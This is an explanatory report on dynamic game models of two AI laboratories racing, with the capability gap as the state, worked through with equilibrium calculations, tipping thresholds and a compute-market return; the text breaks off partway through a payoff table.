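# Two AI laboratories racing: dynamic games in which the state is the gap in capability

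## What is a capability gap, and why describe a race by it?

A dynamic game is a mathematical model of people or organisations that make repeated choices, each of which changes the situation in which they choose next. Economists have used these models since the early 1980s to study firms racing to develop a technology. Some have recently applied them to the companies, usually called laboratories, that train the most advanced AI systems. In both cases, they ask whether the race speeds up, settles at a steady pace or slows to a stop when each side invests whatever suits it best, given what the other side does.

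The simplest useful model of the race has two laboratories and one state variable, the gap between their capabilities. This severe simplification works better for some questions than for others.

### The parts of the game

The capability gap is g = q1 − q2, where q1 and q2 are the capabilities of laboratories 1 and 2. A positive gap means laboratory 1 is the leader and laboratory 2 the follower, and a gap of zero is parity. The frontier is the capability of whichever laboratory is ahead.

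The gap compares the two laboratories' capabilities by ratio rather than by difference, so it uses logarithms. If the first laboratory's best system reliably completes tasks 8 hours long and the second's manages 6 hours, the gap is g = ln(8/6) = 0.29. Laboratories at 80 and 60 hours would have the same gap. Laboratories at 80 and 78 hours would be almost level, with a gap of 0.03, even though they are 2 hours apart like the first pair.

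In every period each laboratory picks a training investment, x1 or x2, which raises its capability. Doubling the investment more than doubles the cost. The gap then moves by a rule, here in the form it takes in *The Power Game* (2026), an unsigned and unreviewed draft:

g′ = (1 − μ)g + x1 − x2

Here g′ is the next period's gap and μ is the imitation rate, the share of the gap that copying, leaks and published work remove each period at no cost to the follower. With μ at 0.1 and equal investments, a gap of 0.29 shrinks to 0.26 in one period. To keep the gap at 0.29, the leader has to out-invest the follower by about 0.03 every period.

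Finally, the private return is what a laboratory earns at a given gap, before subtracting the cost of training. In *The Power Game*, the laboratories invest first, the gap then changes, and the new gap determines what they earn that period.

### A two-period example

Predicting what the laboratories will do takes some game theory, which a small example can show. Suppose each laboratory can either train, which costs 3 and raises its capability by one notch, or rest. Neither can imitate the other. A laboratory earns 16 if it leads by two notches, 10 if it leads by one, 5 if the two are level, 1 if it trails by one, and nothing if it trails by two. The laboratories start level and play twice.

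We start with the last period, when there is no future left to consider, and assume the laboratories are still level. If its rival rests, a laboratory gets 10 − 3 = 7 by training and 5 by resting. If its rival trains, it gets 5 − 3 = 2 by training and 1 by resting. In both cases training is the *best response*, the choice that gives it the most given what the rival does. Both therefore train, and each gets 2. A pair of choices is a *Nash equilibrium* when each is a best response to the other, so that neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium need not be good for the two sides, and here each would have got 5 if both had rested.

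If laboratory 1 enters the last period one notch ahead, it does better by training than by resting, whatever the follower does. The follower would then have to spend 3 on training to stay one notch behind and earn only 1, so it rests and gets nothing. The leader gets 16 − 3 = 13.

These results are the *value function* for the last period, which gives the total a laboratory expects to earn from then on at each gap. That total is 13 when the laboratory is one notch ahead, 2 at parity, and 0 when it is one notch behind.

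With those three numbers we can solve the first period. *Discounting* means that a laboratory values later earnings less than present ones. Suppose a unit next period is worth 0.9 today. If both laboratories rest in the first period, each gets 5 now and 0.9 × 2 later, or 6.8 in total. A laboratory that trains while its rival rests gets 7 now and 0.9 × 13 later, or 18.7. The gain from training while the rival rests is therefore 2 in the last period and 11.9 in the first, and the increase comes from what a lead is worth afterwards. Both laboratories train in the first period too, and each collects 3.8 over the two periods. If both had rested throughout, each would have collected 9.5.

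The solution is a rule for each laboratory, which is to train at parity or when ahead, and to rest when behind in the last period. A pair of such rules is a *Markov-perfect equilibrium* if each is a best response to the other at every gap that can arise. The method of working from the last period back to the first, which economists call backward induction, extends to any finite number of periods. With other returns, however, a state can have several equilibria, or only equilibria in which the laboratories randomise. *The Power Game* acknowledges that where there are several, the modeller has to choose one, and that the choice is an economic assumption.

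### Rules and committed plans

Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions*, defined a Markov strategy as one that depends only on past events that still affect payoffs. If the laboratories are level, their Markov strategies do not depend on how they became level.

That excludes some natural behaviour, such as "we hold back as long as you do, and if you ever break the understanding we race for good". Such a threat depends on history, so it needs the wider class of *subgame-perfect equilibria*, in which play must be a Nash equilibrium after every possible history but may depend on all of it. Maskin and Tirole also report an objection by the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein, that it is odd to call players rational if they still believe the other side follows a fixed rule after watching it depart from that rule seventeen times. They answer that the players in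 such a game are really unsure of each other's preferences, and that the game needs a version of the concept in which beliefs update. The answer is fair, but AI laboratories plainly are unsure of each other, so the version without updating beliefs leaves out something important about them.

A rule also differs from a *committed plan* (in the literature, an open-loop strategy), an investment path that a laboratory fixes at the start and never revises. In the two-period example, the plan "train, then train again" produces the same play as the rules do, but the two differ when something goes wrong. If laboratory 2's first training run fails, it enters the last period a notch behind. Under the rule it then rests and loses nothing more, whereas under the plan it trains again, spending 3 to earn 1.

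In the survey *Stochastic Games in Economics and Related Fields*, Amir explains that when nothing is random, an equilibrium in committed plans remains an equilibrium even if the players are free to react, because a player gains nothing by reacting to a rival who won't. But it is generally not subgame-perfect. Amir reports broad agreement that committing to a complete course of action over an indefinite future is unrealistic in most cases, and attributes the early popularity of such plans to their being much easier to solve.

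Open-loop strategies, which fix a player's actions in advance whatever its rival does, are sometimes reasonable. *Dynamic Game Results of the Acquisition of New Technology* gives the example of a union contract that obliges a firm to keep its whole workforce whatever its competitor does. A laboratory that has signed for years of computing power is partly in the same position. Open-loop and closed-loop equilibria may also be nearly the same when every player is small, because nobody bothers to react to a small rival's deviation, but this doesn't help when there are only two laboratories. *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Equilibria in Dynamic Games with Many Players* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) investigates when the two nearly coincide.

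### When one number is enough

*The Power Game* uses the way long tasks fail to explain why the gap matters, rather than the two capabilities separately. It treats a task as a chain of n steps that a single error ruins. A system of capability q completes the chain with probability exp(−n·e^(−q)). Raising q by 1 lets the system handle chains 2.72 times as long at the same reliability, so capability is in effect the logarithm of the task length that a system can manage. If a finished task is worth an amount proportional to n^a, where a measures how steeply value rises with length, then a producer who picks the most profitable length gets a value of K·e^(aq) from the system, where K is a constant.

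Divide one laboratory's value by the other's, and both K and the general level of capability cancel:

K·e^(a·q1) / K·e^(a·q2) = e^(a·g)

For a given a, relative value depends only on the gap. For the 8-hour and 6-hour laboratories, the leader's system is worth a third more than the follower's if a is 1, and 78 percent more if a is 2. The percentages are the same at 80 and 60 hours.

The result holds only if buyers move on to longer tasks as systems improve. *The Power Game* also has households with a fixed set of everyday tasks. For them value levels off, and once both systems can do all of those tasks, a gap of 0.29 is worth almost nothing.

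I think the second catch is more serious than the draft's brief treatment of it implies. The relative gap doesn't determine how much money a lead is worth. A lead of one third is worth 1 billion dollars when the follower's system is worth 3 billion, and 10 billion when it is worth 30 billion. For earnings to depend on the gap alone, the modeller has to remove the growth of the market. *The Power Game* does this with a formula that amounts to dividing the leader's advantage by the geometric mean of the two systems' values. In such a model, a race can't intensify simply because AI as a whole is becoming more valuable, unless the modeller adds that effect.

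Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, include the level of capability as well as the gap. In their model, a laboratory's own progress raises its profit by more than equal progress by its rival lowers it, so both earn more when they advance together. The risk of disaster depends on how far the frontier is ahead of safety work. The state therefore consists of the two laboratories' capabilities and a safety threshold. Because profits are exponential, Fudenberg and Koh can divide out the general level and describe a leader's problem with two numbers, the frontier's distance above the safety threshold and the capability gap. The gap alone is not enough, because two laboratories with equal capabilities may be safe or in great danger.

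### Three things called acceleration

People who say that a race is accelerating may mean that investment is rising, that the frontier is moving faster, or that the gap is widening, and each of these can happen without the others.

Leaving imitation aside, if the laboratories at 8 and 6 hours both add 0.2 to their capability in this period and 0.4 in the next, investment rises and the frontier speeds up, but the gap stays at 0.29. If instead the leader keeps adding 0.2 while the follower gives up, total investment falls, the frontier moves at its old speed, and the gap widens to 0.49 within a period. If the follower doubles its efforts but is still behind, investment rises and the gap narrows, but the frontier moves no faster because only the leader moves it.

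The rule for the gap depends on the two investments only through their difference, x1 − x2, so one has to look at the investments as well as the path of g to tell whether two laboratories with equal capability are both investing heavily or both investing little.

The logarithmic scale also affects what counts as acceleration. A frontier that gains 0.69 every period moves at a constant speed on the capability scale. Its task length doubles every period, from 8 hours to 16 to 32, so a plot in hours looks like rapid acceleration. On the capability scale, the frontier accelerates only if the doubling time gets shorter.

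### Where the idea comes from

The oldest related models are equations for arms races. Between the world wars, Lewis Fry Richardson modeled each nation's armaments as growing in response to the other's and shrinking under the burden of their cost. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) recounts that Intriligator and Brito recast the problem in 1984 by asking when an arms buildup pushes the system over a threshold and when the system settles.

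Patent-race models introduced firms that optimise. In the first models, from around 1980, each firm chose its investment once, and the first to succeed won the patent. Success was random and its probability did not depend on past effort, so no firm could be ahead before the race was won. Amir notes that these games reduce to static ones. Models in which a firm could take the lead soon followed. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Drew Fudenberg and co-authors asked when an arbitrarily small head start is enough to drive a rival out. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, let effort vary with the distance between the competitors. Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, then asked the question in its modern form, which is whether the gap between two firms tends to grow or shrink. *The Power Game* is presented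 as part of this literature and adds a market for computing power. Fudenberg and Koh add a shared disaster, prompted by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call in September 2026 to slow frontier AI development so that safety work can catch up.

Unlike a race to a finish line, a gap game has no winner. The leader benefits in every period that it stays ahead, but it can lose its lead. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) instead models a race in which progress counts towards a prize awarded at the end. Two companies develop either safely, gaining one unit of progress a round, or unsafely, gaining one and a half. From the fifth round on, the race ends with probability 0.2 after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average.

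A game whose state is the gap also differs from a forecast of the gap. Lambertini's textbook *Differential Games in Industrial Economics* illustrates the difference with predators and prey: two equations determine how both populations change, and neither population controls anything. Some models of AI are of this type. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* traces the growth of capabilities while holding everyone's actions constant, and does not claim to find an equilibrium in strategies that respond to the state. Even an accurate forecast cannot show how the laboratories would change their behaviour if chips became more expensive or copying became easier, which is what a game is designed to show.

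### What a single gap hides

*The Task Frontier Race* (2026), another unsigned draft, makes the most direct objection to describing the state with a single number. It divides capability into two parts, one for long tasks and one for tasks that allow few mistakes. Coding tasks are long, but a programmer can run tests and try again, while driving tasks are short and leave little room for error.

Suppose that two projects cost the same. Better tools add 3 units of length and 1 of reliability, while better error-checking adds 1 of length and 3 of reliability. If a unit of length is worth 2 and a unit of reliability is worth 1, as might be the case in coding, better tools are worth 7 and better error-checking is worth 5. If those values are reversed, as in driving, error-checking is worth 7 and tools are worth 5. If capability were a single number, and each project raised it by the same amount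 in every market, the same project would be worth more in both.

The algebra is right, but the result depends on assuming that a project yields the same amount in every market. The draft concedes that a one-number model reproduces the reversal if yields differ between markets. When it turns to whether leads grow, the draft itself combines the two capabilities into one number, a weighted "appeal gap". Its argument therefore counts against using a single gap to predict *what* laboratories will invest in, but much less against using one gap per market to ask *how much* they will invest. An averaged gap is misleading when each laboratory leads in one kind of capability, because it puts them at parity while every customer sees a clear leader.

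Describing a race among more than two laboratories takes more than one gap. With three laboratories, it takes two, and the leader may care a great deal whether the third is just behind the second or far behind it.

A rule that ties investment to the gap assumes that both laboratories know the gap, but they may not if either has trained models it hasn't released. Fudenberg and Koh examine a version in which each laboratory sees its own capability immediately but sees its rival's only after a fixed delay, when the rival deploys. A laboratory that speeds up in secret gains ground for the whole delay before its rival can respond. In the meantime, the rival reacts to the public gap, which may be out of date by the length of the delay.

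## How much does each laboratory invest in the simplest model?

In the two-period example, both laboratories paid to train when they were level, and they ended up level again. The same can happen in a race with no last period, and in the simplest version of that race, a short formula gives how much each laboratory spends.

The rule for the gap stays as it was, except that the period shrinks until investment becomes a continuous flow:

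dg/dt = x1 − x2 − μg

The left side is the speed at which the gap changes. Training at rate x costs c·x²/2 per period, where c sets how expensive training is, and both laboratories discount future earnings at rate ρ. Economists call this kind of game linear-quadratic because the state follows a linear rule and the payoffs contain no terms beyond squares. Such games are popular because they can be solved by hand, and textbooks such as *LQ Dynamic Optimization and Differential Games* cover both reacting rules and committed plans. The solutions and numbers below are original calculations using these standard methods. The numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for real laboratories.

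### When every unit of lead is worth the same

Suppose that laboratory 1 earns kg and laboratory 2 earns −kg, so one gains from the gap what the other loses. Both earn zero when they are level. Adding the same fixed income to both would not change their decisions, so a negative number here means that a laboratory earns less than it would at parity with no training, not necessarily that it makes a loss.

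Let V(g) be laboratory 1's value function and V′(g) its slope, which is what a small extra lead is worth. The value function has to satisfy

ρV(g) = kg − c·x1²/2 + V′(g)·(x1 − x2 − μg)

We can think of the laboratory's position as an asset worth V. An owner who discounts at rate ρ wants a yield of ρV, which has to come from current earnings after training costs plus the change in the asset's value as the gap moves.

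The laboratory chooses x1 to maximize the right side. At the margin, each unit of investment costs c·x1 and increases its lead by an amount worth V′(g), so the laboratory invests until the two are equal, at x1 = V′(g)/c.

Now guess that the value function is a straight line, V(g) = V0 + Ag, so that a unit of lead is worth A at every gap. Both laboratories then invest A/c and their efforts cancel in the rule for the gap. What remains is

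ρV0 + ρAg = kg − A²/(2c) − μAg

This has to hold at every gap, so the terms in g must balance by themselves: ρA = k − μA. That gives

A = k/(ρ + μ) and x = k/(c(ρ + μ))

In the formula for A, a unit of lead earns k per period, but imitation erodes the lead at rate μ and discounting reduces the value of later earnings at rate ρ.

This and later calculations use k = 0.06, c = 1, ρ = 0.1 and μ = 0.05 unless the text says otherwise. A unit of lead is then worth 0.4, and each laboratory invests 0.4 at every gap, whether it is ahead or behind. Because these equal investments cancel out, only imitation changes the gap, halving it every 13.9 periods. If copying raises the follower without setting the leader back, the frontier advances by 0.4 per period, and the leader's task length doubles about every 1.7 periods for as long as the race lasts.

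### Paying to stay level

At parity, each laboratory spends 0.4²/2 = 0.08 per period, and the two remain level. Discounted at 10 percent, this spending totals 0.8 for each laboratory. If neither invested, each would have a payoff of 0. If laboratories at parity earned a fixed 0.2 per period, the race would cost each two fifths of its income.

Resting alone is worse still. Suppose laboratory 2 never trains while laboratory 1 keeps investing 0.4. The lead climbs towards 8 (an absurd figure, a factor of nearly 3,000 in task length, but the model has no ceiling). Laboratory 1's returns from it have a present value of 1.6, of which it spends 0.8 on training, so it comes out 0.8 ahead. Laboratory 2 loses 1.6. The four outcomes have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma:

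| | Rival rests | Rival invests 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0 | −1.6 |
| Invest 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

Investing is better by 0.8 in either column. Investing 0.4 is also the best choice against any fixed path of investment by the rival, because a unit of lead earns k per period whatever the gap.

"Waste" here means waste from the laboratories' point of view. The private return leaves out the better systems that customers get from the race and the risks that the public may bear.

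*Perfect equilibrium in a model of competitive arms accumulation* (van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw, 1987) describes the same trap for two countries whose security depends on the difference between their stocks of weapons. Governments pay for weapons with taxes that reduce their citizens' consumption and leisure. A world authority that gave both countries equal weight would stop all investment in weapons and let the stocks wear out, since equal additions on both sides leave each country exactly as secure as before. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw conclude that a treaty to do this wouldn't hold, because each country gains by breaking it whenever it wants a lead. Wear and tear shrinks the gap in weapons just as imitation shrinks a gap in capability, and the algebra is the same.

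At parity, each laboratory spends k²/(2c(ρ + μ)²), so doubling k, the worth of a lead, quadruples spending. Halving the cost parameter c doubles investment to 0.8 and raises spending to 0.16, because the laboratories increase training by more than enough to offset the saving. Faster imitation reduces both investment and spending because a lead fades sooner. With μ at 0.15, each laboratory invests only 0.24 and spends 0.03.

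Patience also makes matters worse. Lowering the discount rate from 0.1 to 0.05 raises investment to 0.6 and spending to 0.18, because a more patient laboratory gives more weight to the future earnings from being ahead. In repeated games, patience usually helps cooperation because patient players care more about future punishment, but the constant rule of 0.4 contains no punishment.

### When a lead becomes worth more, or less, as it grows

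A linear return is a special case. The next simplest return adds a quadratic term, (m/2)g², to what each laboratory earns. The leader's next unit of lead is then worth k + mg per period, and the follower's next unit of catching up is worth k − mg. Further progress is therefore worth more to the leader if m is positive and more to the follower if m is negative. The sign of m depends on how the laboratories sell the systems they have trained.

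The two laboratories together now earn m·g². So a positive m also means that their combined earnings are higher when one is well ahead, and a negative m means that they are highest at parity.

The method of solution is the same, with one more term in the guess. Let a unit of lead be worth V′(g) = A + Sg, so that S measures how fast the worth of a lead rises as the lead grows. Laboratory 1 invests (A + Sg)/c. Laboratory 2 sees the same gap from the other side and invests (A − Sg)/c. Putting both into the value equation and balancing the terms in g² and in g gives

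3S²/c − (ρ + 2μ)S + m = 0

A = k/(ρ + μ − S/c)

The equation for S has two roots. The smaller one goes to zero as m does, which leads back to the straight-line case, so it is the natural one to use. The difference between the two investments is 2Sg/c, and the gap therefore moves by

dg/dt = (2S/c − μ)g

Imitation shrinks the gap at rate μ. The laboratories' own reactions also shrink it if S is negative, but widen it if S is positive.

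| m | Investment at parity | Spending at parity, per period | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.005 | 0.35 | 0.063 | halves in 7.8 periods |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.080 | halves in 13.9 periods |
| 0.002 | 0.44 | 0.095 | halves in 27 periods |
| 0.0033 | 0.50 | 0.125 | grows 1% per period |

In the last row the race tips, meaning that a small lead grows. When the laboratories are at 8 and 6 hours, the gap is 0.29. If m is 0.0033, the leader then invests 0.509 and the follower 0.491. This difference adds 0.0174 to the gap each period and imitation removes 0.0145, so the lead grows by 0.0029, or 1 percent. An outsider comparing the two training budgets would have trouble telling this race from one in which the follower catches up.

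Tipping begins where the laboratories' reactions exactly offset imitation, at 2S/c = μ. Putting that value of S back into its equation gives the threshold

m = cμ(μ + 2ρ)/4

which is 0.003125 here. The formula does not contain k. The basic worth of a lead determines how hard both laboratories train, but it has no influence on whether the lead grows. That depends on how quickly the worth of a lead rises, set against the cost of training and the speed of copying. At the threshold, each extra unit of gap (a factor of 2.72 in task length) makes a further unit worth about 5 percent more than it is at parity. So the curvature needn't be dramatic, at least when copying is slow.

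The threshold formula holds only if μ is no greater than ρ. If μ is greater, copying erodes a lead faster than the laboratories discount the future, and the solution never tips. Even at the most favourable m for which this solution exists, the lead grows at a rate of at most (ρ − μ)/3, which is 1.7 percent per period with these numbers.

### What changes if the laboratories commit in advance

If both laboratories follow committed plans, each takes the rival's path as given and doesn't expect an extra unit of lead today to change what the rival does tomorrow. That unit is worth the discounted sum of what it will earn along the planned path.

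Under committed plans, two laboratories that start with equal capability both plan to keep it equal. A unit of lead then earns k in every period and is worth k/(ρ + μ) = 0.4 for every value of m, so investment at parity is always 0.40. Under reacting rules, investment at parity ranges from 0.35 to 0.50 over the values of m in the table.

Away from parity, the planned investments still differ by 2Sg/c, but S now solves

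2S²/c − (ρ + 2μ)S + m = 0

The coefficient on S²/c falls from 3 to 2 because one of the three S²/c terms came from the rival's reaction, which commitment removes. Tipping now starts at m = cμ(ρ + μ)/2, or 0.00375 instead of 0.003125. When m is 0.0033, a lead grows by 1 percent per period if the laboratories react to each other but shrinks by 0.8 percent per period if they have committed. When m is −0.005, commitment makes little difference, and the gap halves in 7.6 periods with it and 7.8 without it.

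The formula A = k/(ρ + μ − S/c) explains the difference. When S is positive, a laboratory that gains a unit of lead can expect its rival to cut investment by S/c per period from then on, so the lead lasts longer. With m at 0.0033, S/c is 0.03. The extra unit then shrinks as if copying eroded it at 2 percent per period instead of 5, which raises its worth from 0.4 to 0.5. Each laboratory therefore invests partly to make the other invest less. At parity both do this, and neither ends up ahead. When S is negative, the rival responds by investing more, so the lead fades faster and each laboratory has less reason to pursue it.

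Jun and Vives (2004), in *Strategic incentives in dynamic duopoly*, established this pattern for a broad class of contests between two firms that find it costly to change their prices or output. They compare long-run outcomes under rules and under commitments, and show that the difference depends on whether a firm's expansion hurts its rival and on how the rival responds. When expansion hurts the rival, firms following rules expand more than they would under commitments if the rival responds by cutting back, and less if it responds by expanding too.

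One of their cases closely resembles the race at parity. Two firms compete on price, and both find it expensive to change how much they produce. A firm that cuts its price today takes customers from its rival, which then competes less aggressively later because growing back is costly. Both firms do this, so neither ends up with a weaker rival, and prices stay below those that one-off price competition would produce.

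An earlier model in *Dynamic Duopolistic Competition with Sticky Prices* (Fershtman and Kamien, 1987) supports the same conclusion. Two firms sell a product whose price adjusts slowly. As the adjustment becomes almost instantaneous, the price under committed plans approaches the one from the standard one-off model of competition in quantities, but under reacting rules it settles lower, so competition is tougher.

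Reacting to each other can also make rivalry milder. In the arms race of van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw, each further bit of military advantage adds less to security than the last, which corresponds to a negative m. A country that buys more weapons makes its rival less secure, and expects the rival to buy more in turn. That discourages the purchase, so countries that can watch each other end up with fewer weapons than countries that can't. If each further bit of advantage adds the same amount of security, watching makes no difference, as in the row for m = 0. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw conclude that countries should be encouraged to observe each other's weapons stocks.

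For laboratories that advice is only as good as the assumption about m. With m at −0.005, being able to observe and react lowers each laboratory's spending at parity from 0.080 to 0.063. With m at 0.002, it raises spending to 0.095. Anyone who recommends transparency between laboratories as a way to calm a race would first need to know whether leads have diminishing returns. (Transparency may have other merits, such as letting outsiders check on safety, which this model can't register.)

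### Where the solution stops working

The two laboratories' investments add up to 2A/c regardless of the gap g, because the follower cuts exactly as much as the leader adds. This result comes from restricting both laboratories to linear rules that mirror each other. The solution therefore can't show a discouragement effect strong enough to lower total investment, or a burst of total investment when the laboratories are level. It can show the frontier advancing slightly faster as a lead grows, because the leader invests more.

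The rules also fail at large gaps. When m is positive, the follower's investment falls as the gap widens and reaches zero at g = A/S. Beyond that point the formula makes investment negative, which means the follower would pay to make its own systems worse. *The Power Game* derives the proper rule in an appendix: invest nothing once a further unit of lead has no positive value. A linear rule can't stay flat at zero in this way. When m is 0.0033, the limit is a gap of 16.7, and a lead that starts at 0.29 and grows by 1 percent per period takes about 400 periods to reach it. When m is negative, the problem is in the leader's return. At m = −0.005, that return peaks at a gap of 12 and then falls as the lead grows. A quadratic return is best read as an approximation near parity.

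A smooth approximation to the return may be poor even near parity. *The Power Game* argues that where customers can choose freely between two similar services, the leader collects the whole value of its advantage and the follower collects nothing, so the return has a kink at parity. Because a smooth curve misses this kink, the draft keeps its continuous-time formulas only as local approximations.

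The method also cannot analyze races in which the value of a lead rises steeply. The equation for S has no solution once the curvature m exceeds c(ρ + 2μ)²/12, or 0.00333, so there is no equilibrium in straight-line rules above that value. Tipping therefore occurs only in the narrow range of m between 0.003125 and 0.00333.

### Other equilibria

The most serious difficulty is that the same game can have other equilibria, including some in which investment is a straight-line function of the gap. For m between 0.0025 and 0.0033, the larger root of the equation for S also gives a Markov-perfect equilibrium if we ignore the floor on investment. When m = 0.003, the smaller root has each laboratory investing 0.47 at parity, and a lead halves in about 157 periods. With the larger root, each invests 0.57 at parity, and a lead doubles in about 18 periods. The returns and costs are the same in both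 equilibria, but the laboratories differ between them in how readily each expects the other to back off.

The larger root is less reliable because within about 100 periods the gap widens to the point where the rule breaks down. Below m = 0.0025 this root fails entirely, because the gap would grow so fast that the discounted totals would be infinite. Still, the example shows that returns and costs may not determine whether a race tips.

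Curved rules allow many more equilibria. Bressan and Nguyen (2016), in *Stability of Feedback Solutions for Infinite Horizon Noncooperative Differential Games*, study linear-quadratic games with a single state, under assumptions that cover the gap game when m is negative. They find that such games generally have either exactly one equilibrium in reacting rules or infinitely many, and that there are infinitely many if a certain quadratic expression in the state never reaches zero. For m = −0.005 the expression is 0.125 + 0.0075g², which is always positive. The investment of 0.35 in the table therefore belongs to one of infinitely many equilibria, at least when the gap stays within some bounded range.

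Their main stability theorem is somewhat reassuring. If the true returns and the true rule for the gap differ slightly from the linear-quadratic ones, the altered game has an equilibrium close to the one calculated. However, the approximation doesn't give a unique equilibrium.

All the smooth equilibria in which the two laboratories follow mirror-image rules have one thing in common. Investment at parity is

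x = k/(c(ρ + μ − s))

where s is the amount by which the rival cuts its investment for each unit of lead it loses. If each laboratory expects the other to give way, s is positive and both invest heavily. If each expects the other to fight back, s is negative and both invest little. In the table, m determined s. Once curved rules are possible, s is partly a matter of what the two sides have come to expect.

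The expectation of a fierce response can even stop the wasteful investment altogether. With m = 0, the value equation has another solution in which neither laboratory invests at parity. Once a gap opens, both begin to invest. For small gaps, their investments rise with the square root of the gap, and the follower invests about 3.7 times as much as the leader, so the lead soon disappears. Neither laboratory wants to break away, because it would be investing in a lead that didn't last. The follower is willing to invest heavily because catching up lets both laboratories stop investing. Each laboratory's investment depends only on the current gap, so this is a Markov-perfect equilibrium of the same game in which both could also invest 0.4 for ever.

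Economists have known of such possibilities since 1990, when Mino and Tsutsui's *Nonlinear strategies in dynamic duopolistic competition with sticky prices* returned to the slow-price market and let firms use curved rules. According to *On a Nonlinear Feedback Strategy Equilibrium of a Dynamic Game*, they proved that some of the resulting equilibria come close to what the two firms would achieve by colluding. Straight-line rules had made competition in the same market tougher than commitment did, so that result depended on the restriction to straight lines.

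Many of those early curved rules covered only part of the range of possible states. It is hard to call a rule an equilibrium if it doesn't specify what to do in some situations that could arise. Jaakkola and Wagener (2026), in *Markov-Perfect Equilibria in Differential Games*, solve this problem by allowing rules that jump and defining what happens to the state at a jump. They apply the method to a standard model in which countries emit carbon into a shared atmosphere, and find every equilibrium in which all the countries follow the same rule.

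The straight-line equilibrium, on which most earlier work had concentrated, does badly. Every other equilibrium whose value function has no jumps is at least as good for all the countries, from any starting point. In a calibrated example, moving to the best equilibrium closes 50 to 100 percent of the welfare gap between the straight-line equilibrium and full cooperation. In the good equilibria, countries keep emissions low at a threshold stock of carbon because, if anyone pushed the stock above it, all of them would emit more and the world would drift to a dirtier long-run state. Jaakkola and Wagener suggest that climate negotiators should therefore aim to agree on a good equilibrium. They also find equilibria worse than the straight-line one, in which every country emits heavily because the others do and none could reverse the situation alone.

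Their ranking doesn't automatically carry over to laboratories. Every country's emissions add to the same stock of carbon, while two laboratories push the gap in opposite directions. Also, if two laboratories speed up together, the gap stays at zero, so a rule based on a threshold in the gap gives neither a reason to respond. A threshold in the stock of carbon doesn't have this weakness.

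## What does a lead earn when computing power is scarce?

The linear race took the value of a lead and the cost of training as given, but *The Power Game* derives both. The value of a lead comes from the tasks that customers want done, and the cost of training comes from a market in which laboratories and households compete for the same chips. The draft is unsigned and unreviewed, so its claims depend entirely on their derivations. Most of the algebra holds up when rederived. The numerical examples are this report's own calculations unless attributed to the draft.

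### Households level off, producers do not

Households have a fixed set of everyday tasks, so their gains from more capable AI eventually run out. The draft gives the probability of completing a chain of n steps as exp(−n·e^(−q)), where q is capability. Suppose a task takes 100 steps. At q = 4.6, the system errs about once in 100 steps and completes the task 37 percent of the time. A system that errs a tenth as often completes it 90 percent of the time, and another tenfold improvement brings that to 99 percent. For any fixed set of tasks with finite average length, the value of a further unit of capability shrinks towards zero at least as fast as e^(−q).

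Producers can choose their tasks. A completed chain of n steps is worth b·n^a to them, so a longer chain pays more but fails more often. They pick the n that maximizes

b·n^a·exp(−n·e^(−q))

Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives a/n = e^(−q). The best length is therefore n = a·e^q, and the system is then worth

b·(a/e)^a·e^(aq) = K·e^(aq)

Cutting the error rate to a tenth multiplies this value by 10 if a is 1 and by 100 if a is 2, however good the system already is.

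The draft doesn't discuss an odd implication of its formula, that the success rate at the best task length is e^(−a) regardless of capability. With a = 1, producers always choose tasks that fail 63 percent of the time. When they get a better system, they lengthen the tasks until failures are as common as before. That makes sense only if a failed attempt does little damage, and in the draft it does none. If a failure does damage in proportion to the value of the task, the value of the system still grows as e^(aq), but producers pick shorter tasks and K falls.

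The assumption that one error ruins everything also matters less than it seems. *The Task Frontier Race* includes a formula for tasks in which the system can notice a mistake and try again. One retry raises a step's probability of success from p to 1 − (1 − p)². An error rate of 1 in 100 becomes 1 in 10,000, so the system manages chains about 100 times as long, and its value grows roughly as e^(2aq). If we measure capability by the length of task that a system manages with retries, value is still proportional to length to the power a. The formula doesn't apply where nobody notices the mistakes, or where they do harm before anyone can correct them.

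### A prize in two parts

The draft splits the value at the frontier into a share s that somebody wins once and a share 1 − s that a laboratory can sell repeatedly.

A discovery that only the first to make it can patent would be a one-time prize. If each laboratory's chance of solving the problem at any moment is proportional to the value of its system, laboratory 1 solves it first with probability

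e^(a·q1) / (e^(a·q1) + e^(a·q2)) = 1/(1 + e^(−ag))

This is the logistic curve, written L(ag). With a = 1, a laboratory at 8 hours beats one at 6 hours with probability 8/14, or 57 percent. The draft subtracts one half from this probability, so that equal laboratories each get zero and the follower's loss equals the leader's gain.

The repeatable part covers work that customers buy every day. In the draft, customers see no difference between the two services except quality, and the laboratories compete on price, which economists call Bertrand competition. The leader can charge for its advantage in quality, but if it charged more, its customers would switch. The follower earns zero because it sells nothing even when it cuts its price to cost. The leader earns the quality difference, which in the draft's units is e^(ag/2) − e^(−ag/2). At 8 and 6 hours, this is 0.29 per unit of repeatable value.

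Together the two parts give the private return

π(g) = ω·[s·(L(ag) − 1/2) + (1 − s)·max(0, e^(ag/2) − e^(−ag/2))]

where ω is the size of the stake.

This return has a kink at parity. A small extra lead is worth ωa(1 − 3s/4) per unit to a laboratory that is just ahead. A small step towards parity is worth only ωas/4 per unit to one that is just behind, because catching up halfway wins no customers. With ω = a = 1 and s = 0.5, the two slopes are 0.625 and 0.125. The kink disappears only if the whole prize is one-time. It would be less sharp if some customers stayed with the weaker system out of habit or preference. The draft leaves such customers out, and their number matters a good deal for what follows.

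### Why two level laboratories don't both rest

Suppose the laboratories are level, neither is training, and only one period is left. Raising capability by x uses x²/2 units of computing power, which cost 1 each. With the numbers above, a step of 0.01 earns a laboratory 0.00625 and costs 0.00005. The gain is proportional to the size of the step and the cost to its square, so a small enough step is always profitable. A step of 0.625 earns 0.39 and costs half that, leaving a profit of about 0.20. It is therefore not an equilibrium for both laboratories to stay idle when they are level.

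In this game a laboratory's best choice depends on what the other does, as we can see by letting each choose only between resting and a step of 0.625. The table gives the payoff to the laboratory choosing the row:

| | Rival rests | Rival trains |
|---|---|---|
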